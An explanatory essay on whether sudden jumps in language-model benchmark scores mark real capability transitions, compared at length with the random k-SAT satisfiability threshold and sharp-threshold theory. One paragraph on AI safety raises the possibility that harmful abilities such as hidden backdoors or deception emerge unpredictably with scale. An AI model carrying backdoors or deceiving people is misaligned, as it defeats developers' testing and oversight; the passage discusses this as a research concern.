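# Does a sudden jump in benchmark success rate mark a real capability transition? The comparison with random k-SAT

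## What is being asked about sudden jumps in benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. On most benchmarks, larger models score higher. On some of these, scores stay near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about what such a rise means. Some think the model has changed in kind, somewhat as water does when it freezes. Others think the model was improving steadily all along, but the scoring rule didn't count the improvement. Physicists and computer scientists had a similar argument about random k-SAT, a family of random logic puzzles in which the chance that a puzzle has a solution drops abruptly as the puzzle gets more constraints. Much of the vocabulary in the benchmark debate comes from that earlier argument.

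The best-known example is arithmetic. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In 2020 OpenAI presented one called GPT-3, trained in eight sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted how GPT-3 and other models did on a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The horizontal axis shows scale, meaning the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it. Computation is counted in single arithmetic operations, and each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same factor. The vertical axis shows the success rate, the fraction of tasks a model gets right. The scoring rule, exact match, gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a model that answers 1,234 when the sum is 1,235 scores 0, the same as for any other wrong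 answer.

GPT-3's success rate stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation. It starts to rise at about 2·10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The success rate of LaMDA, a Google model, starts to rise at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports OpenAI's own, more detailed tests of the same skill. The researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and put a few worked examples before each question. According to the summary in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), every version below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version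 got 80%.

OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model took nearly fourteen times as much computation to train. The two scores would fit anything from a gradual rise to a sudden jump. The gap also explains why accounts of this jump put it in different places. Wei and colleagues date the ability from 13 billion parameters, where the score first rises above the floor, while OpenAI's researchers saw the big jump between 13 and 175 billion.

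There is fairly good evidence that the largest model can add. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions, too few to explain a score of 80%. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating rather than reciting. So the skill looks real, and the dispute is about how it arrived.

### Emergent abilities

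Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near random up to some scale, then rises well above random. Random performance is zero on open arithmetic questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Deciding what counts as near random takes judgement, so two of the researchers went through 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tests, and agreed by hand on which ones to label emergent.

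The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data may be part of the reason. Much smaller models can now do arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of a set of simple additions right. The test differs from OpenAI's, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but a 13-billion-parameter model that fails at sums would now be unusual.

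*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates two properties that the definition combines. One is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. The other is unpredictability, meaning that this happens at a scale nobody foresaw. One can occur without the other. For example, water freezes sharply but at a predictable temperature.

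The sharpness of a jump depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis and how many models are measured along the horizontal axis. Its unpredictability also depends on who is forecasting and what they know. For example, the largest GPT-3 model, when given a single example first, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the problem, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which shares GPT-3's general design, with about eight times the computation, and PaLM beat chance. The researchers' guess was wrong, and it would have been just as wrong if the scores had risen gradually.

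Evidence about the scoring rule is relevant mainly to how sharp a jump is. The usual alternative to a right-or-wrong score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If that probability rises from 1% to 10%, the loss on the token falls from 4.6 to 2.3. But a model that always gives its most likely answer may still be wrong both times, in which case its exact-match score stays at 0. The loss is a continuous metric, meaning that it changes gradually with the model's output probabilities.

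Wei and colleagues checked the loss themselves on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, the loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores were at chance. They concluded that small models improve in ways the benchmark score doesn't capture. They also noted that this smooth improvement didn't let them predict the scale at which the score would jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric, together with test sets too small to register rare successes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong score but climbs smoothly under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

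People who work on AI safety took up the question early because a common way to predict what a large model will do is to test a smaller one. If dangerous abilities appear without warning, those tests won't reveal them in advance. Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, made this argument in 2022. They wrote that overall loss falls so predictably with scale that investing in bigger models becomes much less risky, but that the specific abilities of a bigger model remain hard to anticipate. Their examples, such as addition and programming, were harmless, but they worried that a harmful ability might emerge in the same way. Wei and colleagues listed hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and the writing of harmful content as possibilities. For safety, unpredictability matters more than sharpness, because a developer can prepare for a steep rise it expects. A continuous metric could help predict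 such a rise if it moved early enough and its link to the dangerous ability was understood.

### Phase transitions and yes-or-no questions

Wei and colleagues call the change from near-random to well-above-random performance a "phase transition", meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that one would not have expected from smaller systems. *Emergence* (2025), a survey covering fields from physics to computer science, treats the phrase as more than a metaphor and credits them with making it rigorous. That seems generous, since their paper offers a verbal definition and a set of curves, and the term has a stricter meaning in physics that does not depend on whether the change was expected.

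A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's collective behaviour that comes from very many parts acting on one another. The quantity the experimenter varies is the control parameter, and the quantity whose behaviour distinguishes the two phases is the order parameter. In an iron magnet, the control parameter is the temperature and the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' magnetic directions line up. The magnetisation is zero above a certain temperature and grows continuously from zero as the iron cools below it. In boiling water the order parameter is the density, which changes by a jump. Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the curve for any finite sample is smooth if one looks closely enough, but a piece of iron has so many atoms that the difference is too small to notice.

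Neither example settles how to interpret a curve that records the answer to a yes-or-no question. *What makes a phase transition?* (Zweig, Palla and Vicsek, 2010) uses percolation, the study of how random pieces join up, to explain the difficulty. Suppose each cell of a very large square grid is filled at random with probability p, and filled cells that share a side belong to the same cluster. When p is small, the clusters are tiny. Above a critical value of p, one giant cluster takes up a definite share of the grid, however large the grid is.

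One measure is whether the grid has a giant cluster. In a very large grid, this existence measure flips from no to yes at the critical value. Another measure is the share of the grid that the largest cluster covers. This quantity measure climbs continuously from zero, starting at the same critical value. Someone who saw only a plot of the existence measure would think the transition was a jump, like the change in water's density when it boils, when it is really gradual, like the magnetisation of iron.

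Percolation does go through a phase transition, though. Long-range connection is absent on one side of the critical value and present on the other. The existence measure makes the change look more abrupt than it is, but it jumps where the change happens. Finding a smooth quantity underneath a jump therefore doesn't show that the jump marked no real transition.

### The comparison with k-SAT

A k-SAT puzzle is a formula with variables that can each be true or false. It consists of clauses, and each clause offers k alternatives, of which at least one must hold. A solution is a choice of true or false for every variable that meets all the clauses together. Here is a case with three variables, three clauses and k = 2:

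(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

If x is true, the second clause requires y to be true; if x is false, the first clause does. So y must be true, and the third clause then makes z true as well. Since x can be either true or false, two of the eight possible assignments are solutions.

A fourth clause, (not y or not z), rules out both remaining assignments, so the formula has no solution. Each of the four clauses removes two assignments, taking the count from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and finally 0, but only the fourth changes the answer to "is there a solution?" from yes to no. In this toy case, unlike in percolation, the flip marks no change in how the underlying quantity behaves.

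In random k-SAT, a computer generates each clause by picking k different variables at random and putting a "not" in front of each with probability 1/2. The control parameter is the clause density α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, which was 1 in the example and 4/3 after the extra clause. Researchers generate many formulas at each density and record the fraction that have a solution. This fraction estimates the satisfiability probability, which for k = 3 drops from near 1 to near 0 around a density of 4.27.

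A k-SAT formula either has a solution or doesn't, just as a benchmark answer is either right or wrong. Both curves plot a probability, estimated from many yes-or-no results, against a control parameter. The k-SAT curve falls while the benchmark curve rises, but plotting the share of formulas without a solution makes both rise. Each yes-or-no result also has an underlying quantity, which is the number of solutions for a formula and a measure such as the number of correct digits or the loss for a model's answer.

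The two cases also differ in two ways. Whether a formula has a solution doesn't depend on who tries to solve it, while a success rate measures a model's attempts. The second difference is a problem for the whole comparison. Someone who studies k-SAT can vary the clause density and the number of variables independently. They can therefore measure the transition window, the range of densities over which the probability of a solution falls from, say, 90% to 10%, and see how it changes as the number of variables grows. The threshold is called sharp if the window keeps shrinking relative to the density at which it lies, and coarse if it stays as wide, however steep the curve looks.

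A benchmark curve normally varies only model scale, and it is not obvious what corresponds to the number of variables in k-SAT. One candidate is the length of the answer. The largest GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones, so success clearly depends on how much has to be right at once.

Zweig and colleagues doubted that the satisfiability probability is the order parameter of a phase transition in k-SAT, though they did not deny that k-SAT has phase transitions of some sort. They suggested that a formula with no solutions may not be substantially different from a formula with one solution. The corresponding question about GPT-3 is whether the version that scores 80% at addition works differently from the version that scores 8%, or does the same thing with fewer mistakes.

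## What jumps in random k-SAT, and how sharply?

The average number of solutions of a random k-SAT formula is easy to calculate. At the density where nearly all large formulas lose their last solution, this average is still enormous and is falling at the same steady rate as before.

### The average number of solutions

Take a random formula with n variables and m clauses, so that the clause density α is m/n, and fix one assignment of true and false to the variables before the computer draws the clauses. A clause rules this assignment out only if all k of its alternatives come out false, which has probability 1/2ᵏ, or 1/8 for k = 3. So the assignment survives one clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, each with the same chance, which makes the average number of solutions

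2ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ

or 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ for k = 3. Zweig and colleagues counted solutions by computer and thought it surprising that the averages followed this formula so closely, since a single clause tends to rule out similar assignments together. But the average of a total is the total of the averages whether or not the parts are independent, so the formula is exact.

With 100 variables the average starts at about 10³⁰, and each clause multiplies it by 7/8. After 427 clauses, a density of 4.27, the average formula still has about 220,000 solutions. The average reaches 1 at about 519 clauses. For any number of variables this happens when n ln 2 = m ln(8/7), which means at a density of

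α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19.

Above that density, the average number of solutions is enough to show that almost no large formulas have one. The share of formulas with a solution can't exceed this average, because every satisfiable formula has at least one solution. At a density of 5.5 and 100 variables, the average is 0.016, so at most 1.6% of formulas have a solution. With 1,000 variables, the upper bound is about 10⁻¹⁸.

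Below a density of 5.19, the average number of solutions does not show whether a typical formula has one. Large random 3-SAT formulas typically stop having solutions near 4.267. Between these two densities, nearly all large formulas have no solution, but the average is still huge because the few that can be solved have a vast number of solutions. For example, if 999 formulas out of 1,000 have none and the last one has a million, the average is 1,000.

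The toy formula with x, y and z shows why formulas differ so much in their number of solutions. After three clauses it had two solutions, both with y and z true. The clause (not y or not z) ruled out both, but (y or z) would have ruled out neither. A random clause with two alternatives rules out a quarter of all assignments, but how many of a formula's remaining solutions it rules out depends on what those solutions have in common. Each new clause therefore multiplies the number of solutions by a different, partly random factor, and some formulas end up with far more solutions than a typical one.

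Products of many random factors tend to follow a lognormal distribution. Their logarithms follow a bell curve, and a long tail of very large values pulls the average far above the typical value. Zweig and colleagues found that the solution counts of satisfiable formulas fit this pattern at densities from 4.0 to 4.5. Their formulas had only 30 to 100 variables, but for the explanation of the gap between 4.267 and 5.19 to hold, the distribution only has to be very lopsided, not exactly lognormal.

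Relative to the threshold, the gap is large for k = 2 and very small for large k. For k = 2, the average falls to 1 at a density of 2.41, but the true threshold is exactly 1 (Zakharov 2026, *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*). For large k, *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) gives the threshold as 2ᵏ ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, apart from an error that vanishes as k grows. The average falls to 1 at about 2ᵏ ln 2 − (ln 2)/2. The two expressions differ by exactly 1/2, and for k = 10 they give 708.9 and 709.4.

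### What the experiments measured

Researchers first saw the jump in experiments. Cheeseman and colleagues in 1991 and Mitchell, Selman and Levesque in 1992 were among the earliest to notice it, and they also noticed that programs that search for solutions take longest on formulas near the same density. Wilson reports in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* that early observations put this density at about 4.2 for 3-SAT.

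Kirkpatrick and Selman measured the threshold more carefully in 1994, on formulas with up to 100 variables, and got 4.15 ± 0.05. The curve got steeper as the number of variables, n, increased, and the width of the transition window seemed to shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3). Under that law, the window is a quarter as wide for formulas with eight times as many variables.

When Zweig and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 200 variables, their curves fitted a threshold of 4.12 much better than the now standard 4.267. The standard figure comes from the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets for calculating the behaviour of an infinitely large formula directly. The researchers were not certain why the two values disagreed, but suggested that their formulas were still too small. That explanation is more likely, because mathematicians have since proved the cavity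 method's prediction correct for large k. If 4.267 is correct, the estimate of 4.15 was about 3% too low, and the true value was well outside its stated margin of error.

### Sharp and coarse thresholds

A steep rise in probability is not unusual in itself. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys the general theory, which starts from a collection of N possible items. Each item enters a random selection independently with probability p. The items might be the links in a network or the clauses in a formula. A property of the selection is monotone if adding items can never destroy it. Having no solution is a monotone property of formulas, since adding a clause to a formula with no solution can't create one.

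Bollobás and Thomason proved that every monotone property has a threshold, except those that always hold or never do. That is, the probability of the property rises from near 0 to near 1 within a fixed multiple of the critical value of p, where the property holds half the time. A short modern proof starts with a property that holds with probability 10% at some value of p. If we make 22 independent selections at that p and merge them, the merged selection has the property whenever any one of the 22 does, because merging only adds items. The chance that none of the 22 has it is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so the merged selection has it with probability above 90%. Each item is in the merged selection with probability at most 22p, so no monotone property needs more than a 22-fold increase in p to go from 10% to 90%.

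A 22-fold increase is a little over one order of magnitude. The computation axis in the plots by Wei and colleagues covers many orders of magnitude, so even the slowest monotone property would appear to jump there. The theorem doesn't apply to language models, because training computation is not a random selection of independent items, but it is still a good reason not to read much into how steep a curve looks on such an axis.

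How the window changes as the system grows is more informative. If we flip N coins that each land heads with probability p, the chance of getting at least one head is 10% when p is about 0.105/N and 90% when p is about 2.3/N. The second value is about 22 times the first for every large N, so the threshold is coarse, and as coarse as the proof allows.

If each of 100 coins lands heads with probability p, the probability that at least a third land heads rises from 10% to 90% as p increases from about 0.27 to 0.39. With 10,000 coins, the same rise happens between about 0.327 and 0.339, and this window keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of coins. The coins don't influence one another, so the law of large numbers alone produces this sharp threshold. This is one reason why a sharp threshold is not enough to establish a phase transition.

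One coin can determine whether there is at least one head, but no small group of coins determines whether a third of them are heads. Friedgut generalized this contrast into a criterion: roughly, a threshold is coarse only if a few items, or the presence of some small structure, largely determine the property. Perkins advises expecting a sharp threshold unless there is a reason to expect a coarse one. The threshold for a random network to contain a triangle is coarse because three links are enough to make one. If the network has n points and each pair is linked with probability p, a triangle is 10% likely when p is about 0.86/n and 90% likely when p is about 2.4/n, and the ratio between these two values of p stays the same however large the network is.

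In 3-SAT, the corresponding small structure would be a contradiction among a few clauses. The simplest consists of eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of "nots", which together rule out all eight ways of setting the variables. Large random formulas almost never contain one. At a fixed density, the average number of pairs of clauses that share all three variables is about 3α²/n, which goes to zero as n grows, and a full set of eight is far rarer. Other small contradictions are also rare. When a large random formula has no solution, the contradiction usually involves a great many clauses, and Friedgut's criterion then points to a sharp threshold.

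In a 1999 paper with an appendix by Bourgain, Friedgut proved that random k-SAT has a sharp threshold for every k ≥ 3. The early experimenters were therefore right that the curve keeps getting steeper.

### Whether the threshold settles down

Friedgut proved that for each number of variables n there is a density at which the probability of a solution drops, and that the window around it shrinks relative to that density as n grows. He did not prove that the density approaches a fixed number as n grows. Wilson pointed out that it could in principle drift back and forth forever between the proved bounds, which for 3-SAT were then 3.42 and 4.506. The satisfiability conjecture is that the density does approach a fixed number.

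*Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) settled the question for every k above some constant and showed that the threshold is the one physicists had predicted with the cavity method. The theorem doesn't specify that constant, and the most studied case, k = 3, remained open for another twelve years.

The case k = 3 is no longer open. In 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math* (2026), an index hosted by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists a group of results on limiting thresholds for random SAT. *A limiting satisfiability threshold for every fixed clause size* is one of OpenAI's papers. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains the resolution for human readers and cites a second proof from the same year, by the mathematician Gaia Carenini.

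Friedgut and Bourgain's argument gives an upper limit of order n/log log n clauses on the width of the window. As a fraction of the total number of clauses, this limit shrinks very slowly, because log log n is about 2.6 for a million variables and only about 4.2 for 10³⁰. No one improved the limit for more than 25 years, until Carenini lowered it to order n/log n in *The scaling window of random k-SAT*.

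The width matters for the conjecture because Abbe and Montanari had shown that a bound on it only slightly better than n/log n would have major consequences for whether the threshold converges as n grows. Carenini's first paper fell just short of such a bound. The later paper, described in its title as a proof of the conjecture, achieves one by showing that the width relative to n shrinks at least as fast as some fixed negative power of n.

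Proving that the threshold for k = 3 converges to a number does not by itself give its value. The value 4.267 comes from the cavity method, and its best support is that Ding and colleagues proved that the method gives the correct threshold for large k.

### How fast the window shrinks

Kirkpatrick and Selman inferred the n^(−2/3) law by finite-size scaling, a way of using measurements on small systems to learn about infinitely large ones. For each number of variables they had a curve of satisfiability against density, and the curves grew steeper with n. The next step is to stretch the horizontal axis, replacing the density α by

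y = n^(1/ν) (α − α_c)/α_c

and to look for values of α_c and ν that bring all the curves on top of one another. If they coincide, α_c is the estimated threshold, and ν, the critical exponent, gives the speed at which the window shrinks. Measured as a density, the window narrows in proportion to n^(−1/ν), so a smaller ν means faster narrowing. The law n^(−2/3) corresponds to ν = 1.5.

Wilson collected the exponents that researchers had fitted this way and compared them with what can be proved. The last two columns below show, for each exponent, the factor by which the density window narrows when the number of variables grows a hundredfold.

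| k | fitted ν | proved ν | narrowing under the fit | narrowing under the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | at least 2 | 22 | at most 10 |
| 4 | 1.25 ± 0.05 | at least 2 | 40 | at most 10 |
| 5 | 1.10 ± 0.05 | at least 2 | 66 | at most 10 |
| 6 | 1.05 ± 0.05 | at least 2 | 80 | at most 10 |

Every fitted exponent is too small, and for k = 3 and above the discrepancy is several times the stated error. The proved values hold for very large n and assume that the window follows a power law.

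The limit of 2 was already known for a slightly different way of making formulas. If each possible clause is included independently with some probability, the number of clauses varies between formulas by about √n. This variation alone spreads the threshold over about √n clauses, or n^(−1/2) in density. If every formula has exactly m clauses, this variation disappears, and some properties then have a much sharper threshold. Having at most 4.2n clauses, for example, goes from certain to impossible when a single clause is added. Based on the experiments, researchers had suggested that satisfiability also has a threshold sharper than n^(−1/2) when the number of clauses is fixed.

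Wilson's proof rules that out by identifying a source of random variation that remains. Some clauses contain a variable that appears nowhere else in the formula. Wilson calls these clauses bystanders. Each can be satisfied by setting its private variable the right way, without affecting any other clause, so whether the formula has a solution depends only on the remaining, relevant clauses.

Suppose we start with a random formula that has somewhat more clauses than the threshold requires, and add its relevant clauses one at a time in random order until no solution remains, say at the ℓth relevant clause. We then build a smaller formula from a random sample of b clauses of the large one. The smaller formula has a solution exactly when it contains fewer than ℓ relevant clauses. Even though b is fixed, the number of relevant clauses varies by an amount of order √n, because the sample can include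 more or fewer bystander clauses.

Raising b by one changes the answer only if the extra clause is the ℓth relevant one. Since the number of relevant clauses is spread over a range of order √n, the chance that it equals any particular value is at most of order 1/√n. One more clause therefore shifts the probability of a solution by at most of order 1/√n, so moving that probability from 90% to 10% takes at least some constant multiple of √n clauses. Measured in clauses per variable, the window can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

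This result doesn't undermine Kirkpatrick and Selman's measurements. Near the 3-SAT threshold a variable appears in about 13 clauses on average, and very few variables appear in only one. By Wilson's formula, about 8 clauses in a million are bystanders. A formula needs roughly 28,000 variables to contain one on average, and only about one in 300 formulas with 100 variables has any. Wilson mentions a broader rule that would count more clauses as bystanders, such as those containing an alternative whose opposite appears nowhere in the formula. About two of the 427 clauses in a 100-variable formula would qualify for that reason. Even so, other effects set the width of the curves that Kirkpatrick and Selman measured.

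Wilson's proof also gives only a weak lower bound on the window's width for formulas of ordinary size. For 3-SAT, the bound on the window from 90% to 10% is about 0.0012√n clauses, which is less than one clause until n reaches about 700,000. So a window that narrows as n^(−2/3) may describe formulas with 100 variables well. That rate can't hold for ever, but the experimenters couldn't tell from the fitted curves where it would stop holding.

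Small formulas also make it hard to distinguish one scaling law from another. When the number of variables doubles, the window becomes 1.59 times narrower under the n^(−2/3) law and 1.41 times narrower under the n^(−1/2) law. These widths differ by only about 12%, and an analyst can absorb the difference by adjusting two parameters, α_c and ν.

Attempts to fit the location of the threshold ran into a similar problem. Crawford and Auton estimated how many clauses it takes to leave half of all 3-SAT formulas without a solution, and fitted the result to a straight line in n plus a correction that was another power of n. They first got an exponent ν of 1, and later 3/5. In both versions the correction stays far smaller than √n. According to Wilson, such a small correction can hold for at most one percentage of satisfiable formulas, since otherwise the window would be too narrow. There is no particular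 reason for that percentage to be 50%, and in 2-SAT it is about 91%.

The experiments on small formulas found the right kind of threshold and came within a few per cent of its likely location. But the estimated rate of narrowing was wrong, and it relied on the assumption that a law fitted to a hundred variables would hold for any number of them. Benchmark researchers are in a weaker position than Kirkpatrick and Selman were, because they can't produce thousands of new models. If the length of the answer is treated as n, GPT-3's addition scores provide only four points, from two to five digits, and many different laws would fit them.

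## Is the satisfiability jump a phase transition?

Zweig and colleagues accept that the 3-SAT curve gets steeper as formulas grow, and that k-SAT has phase transitions in other quantities, such as how solutions group together. But they think a genuine phase transition requires proof that the two phases differ in some respect other than the one that defines them. They found no such difference between formulas that have a solution and formulas that don't.

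The demand for an independent marker is good, and it also applies to benchmark curves. The conclusion about 3-SAT is weaker, because other researchers had already found markers that change at the threshold.

### Smooth quantities behind the jump

Zweig and colleagues looked for a quantity in 3-SAT analogous to the size of the largest cluster in percolation, and tried the number of solutions. Neither the average number nor the lognormal distribution of the counts changes abruptly at the threshold. They also averaged the logarithm of one plus the number of solutions, so that a few formulas with huge counts wouldn't dominate. Adding one gives formulas without solutions a value of zero. This average also changed smoothly for formulas with 20 to 80 variables.

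Zweig and colleagues meant the lognormal distribution to replace a more dramatic explanation. In 1996 Monasson and Zecchina had calculated that formulas still have exponentially many solutions at the threshold. They concluded that contradictions must appear abruptly and destroy all the solutions together. Zweig and colleagues agreed that such an event would be a good sign of a phase transition, but they thought the calculation could be explained without one, since a few formulas with a great many solutions can keep the average high.

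This explains the average, but Monasson and Zecchina's calculation was about the typical formula. In *2+p-SAT* (1999), Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues estimated that a typical formula with n variables has about 2^(0.13n) solutions at the 3-SAT threshold, or about 10³⁹ for 1,000 variables. A random clause removes, on average, an eighth of the remaining solutions. At that rate, removing them all would take about 0.675n more clauses, or 675 for 1,000 variables. But the number of clauses spanned by the transition window becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows, so in a large formula near the threshold some clauses must remove almost all the remaining solutions.

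Zweig and colleagues argued that no such avalanche occurs, because a clause removes only the assignments that violate it. That is true, but one clause can still remove nearly all the remaining solutions if nearly all of them agree on its three variables.

The figure of 0.13 comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Counting alone gives a weaker version of the point. At a density of 4.267, about 2.8 variables in a million appear in no clause. Each of these can be true or false without affecting whether the formula is satisfied, so each doubles the number of solutions. A formula with 10 million variables typically has about 28 of them, so if it has any solution, it has hundreds of millions. Almost no very large random formulas near the threshold therefore have exactly one solution, although Zweig and colleagues suggested that a formula with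 no solutions may hardly differ from a formula with exactly one.

In small formulas, however, it is hard to tell a gradual decline in solutions from a sudden loss. With 100 variables, 2^(0.13n) is only about 8,000, and with 30 variables it is about 15. Zweig and colleagues counted solutions in formulas of this size, and drew their satisfiability curves from formulas with at most 200 variables.

The smoothness of their averaged logarithm at 80 variables is not evidence against a transition. Divided by the number of variables, n, the average should approach about 0.13 (in base 2) just below the threshold as n grows. Above the threshold it must approach zero, because almost no formulas have solutions there and the logarithm per variable can't exceed 1. So the smooth curve they plotted should turn into a jump. This jump is not fully independent evidence of a transition, since the average drops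 partly because the share of satisfiable formulas does.

A lognormal distribution of the number of solutions does not rule out a phase transition. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025) cites a 2024 paper titled *The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal*, and random 2-SAT has a phase transition by the measures described below.

Zweig and colleagues also examined how hard the formulas are to solve. Programs take longest near the threshold, and some researchers had treated this peak as a sign of two phases. A standard program assigns values to the variables one at a time, simplifies the formula after each choice, and goes back to change an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. The possible choices form a tree. The program stops at the first solution it finds, so it has to search the whole tree only when there is no solution.

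As the density rises, contradictions appear sooner and the tree shrinks, but solutions also become rarer, so the program has to search a larger share of the tree before it finds one. For satisfiable formulas, these two effects together make the work of searching peak near the threshold. Zweig and colleagues then had a program count all the solutions, which makes it search the whole tree for every formula. The work of counting fell smoothly as density rose, with no peak.

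This is a good argument against using the peak as evidence, because the peak depends on when the program stops, but it is a poor argument against a transition. The counting experiment also used small formulas, and one quantity can undergo a transition while another changes smoothly. The growth of computational effort with n is better evidence than the location of its peak, and Monasson and colleagues found that this growth differs between kinds of formula.

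### Jumps in systems without interacting parts

The rest of the 2010 argument relies on simple systems that have a jump but, in the researchers' view, no phase transition. One is a biased coin, for which Zweig and colleagues simulated 10 to 10,240 tosses and checked whether there were more heads than tails. As in the earlier coin example, the share of heads passes smoothly through 1/2, and the jump comes only from asking which side has the majority.

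The coupon collector's problem looks more like a physical transition. There are n kinds of coupon, and a collector draws coupons at random until every kind has turned up. The average number of draws needed is

n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n ln n + 0.577n.

Zweig and colleagues divided the number of draws by this average and plotted the fraction of collections that were complete against this ratio, with the number of kinds, n, ranging from 10 to 1,000. The fraction rose where the ratio was near 1, and it rose more steeply for larger n. They lined up the curves by stretching the horizontal axis by n^0.17. For the coin, the exponent is 0.5, which follows from the law of large numbers. The coupons have no influence on one another, even though researchers often take an unusual exponent as a hint of collective behaviour.

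An exact calculation shows that 0.17 is not a true exponent. After t draws, a given kind is still missing with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, or about e^(−t/n). If t = n ln n + cn, this probability is e^(−c)/n, so on average e^(−c) kinds are missing. For large n the number of missing kinds follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of many rare events, which gives

P(complete) ≈ exp(−e^(−c)).

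This probability is 10% at c ≈ −0.83 and 90% at c ≈ 2.25. The window is therefore about 3.08n draws wide. Dividing by the average number of draws gives a relative width of

3.08 / (ln n + 0.577),

which shrinks as 1/ln n, more slowly than any power of n.

If we fit a power law near a particular n anyway, its exponent is 1/(ln n + 0.577), which is 0.35 at n = 10, 0.17 at about n = 200, 0.13 at n = 1,000 and 0.07 at a million. The fitted value describes the middle of the range that Zweig and colleagues simulated, and it would keep falling for larger collections. This correction doesn't affect their main point, because the coupon collector still has a sharp threshold even though its parts don't interact. It also shows how easily a power law can fit well over two orders of magnitude when no true exponent exists.

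They linked the problem to 3-SAT by treating every assignment of true and false to the variables as a coupon, which is collected when a clause rules that assignment out. Each clause collects an eighth of all the coupons at once, and the formula becomes unsatisfiable when every coupon has been collected. They acknowledged that the coupons a clause collects are not independent, and said that the effect was hard to estimate.

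If the assignments were independent, the number of surviving solutions would follow a Poisson distribution with average 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, where n is the number of variables and m is the number of clauses. The threshold would be at 5.19 clauses per variable, and the probability of having no solution would rise from 10% to 90% over about 23 clauses, whatever the number of variables. In actual random 3-SAT, the threshold is near 4.267, and by Wilson's theorem this rise takes at least on the order of √n clauses. So the dependence between assignments, which the coupon analogy leaves out, affects both where the threshold is and how its width changes with n.

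Zweig and colleagues built a toy model to reproduce the gap between the threshold and 5.19. Each toy formula is a number that starts at 2ⁿ. For every clause, the computer multiplies it by a random factor between 0 and 1, with an average of about 7/8. The spread of the factors grows with density, as the researchers had observed in real formulas. A toy formula counts as unsatisfiable once its number drops below 1. The printed expression for the average factor above a density of 3.8 contains the term 0.170α, which is probably a misprint for 0.017α. The printed term would almost stop the number from falling, whereas 0.017α gives the required 7/8.

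The average number reaches 1 at a density of 5.19, as in 3-SAT, but the share of "unsatisfiable" toy formulas jumps at 4.76. The typical number is below the average because a few toy formulas with unusually large numbers pull the average up. The logarithm of each number is a sum of many independent random terms, so the numbers follow a lognormal distribution. By the law of large numbers, most of them decline along nearly the same path and cross 1 at nearly the same density.

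The toy model shows that a sharp threshold, a lognormal count and a gap below 5.19 can occur together without a phase transition. But it lacks 3-SAT's sudden loss of solutions. A typical count in the toy model shrinks gradually to 1 and then to 0.9 and 0.8, and only the label changes at 1. In 3-SAT, if the replica calculation is even roughly right, the typical number of solutions is still exponentially large just before they disappear.

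### Whether a sharp threshold is enough

Some mathematical physicists would call the satisfiability jump a phase transition without further evidence. Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, defines a phase transition as a discontinuous change in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies continuously. His main example is percolation on an infinite square grid, where each link between neighbouring points is present with probability p. The probability that an infinite cluster exists jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2. He calls this an archetypal phase transition, although the quantity that jumps is the probability that something exists. He adds that a sharp threshold is often the finite version of a phase transition.

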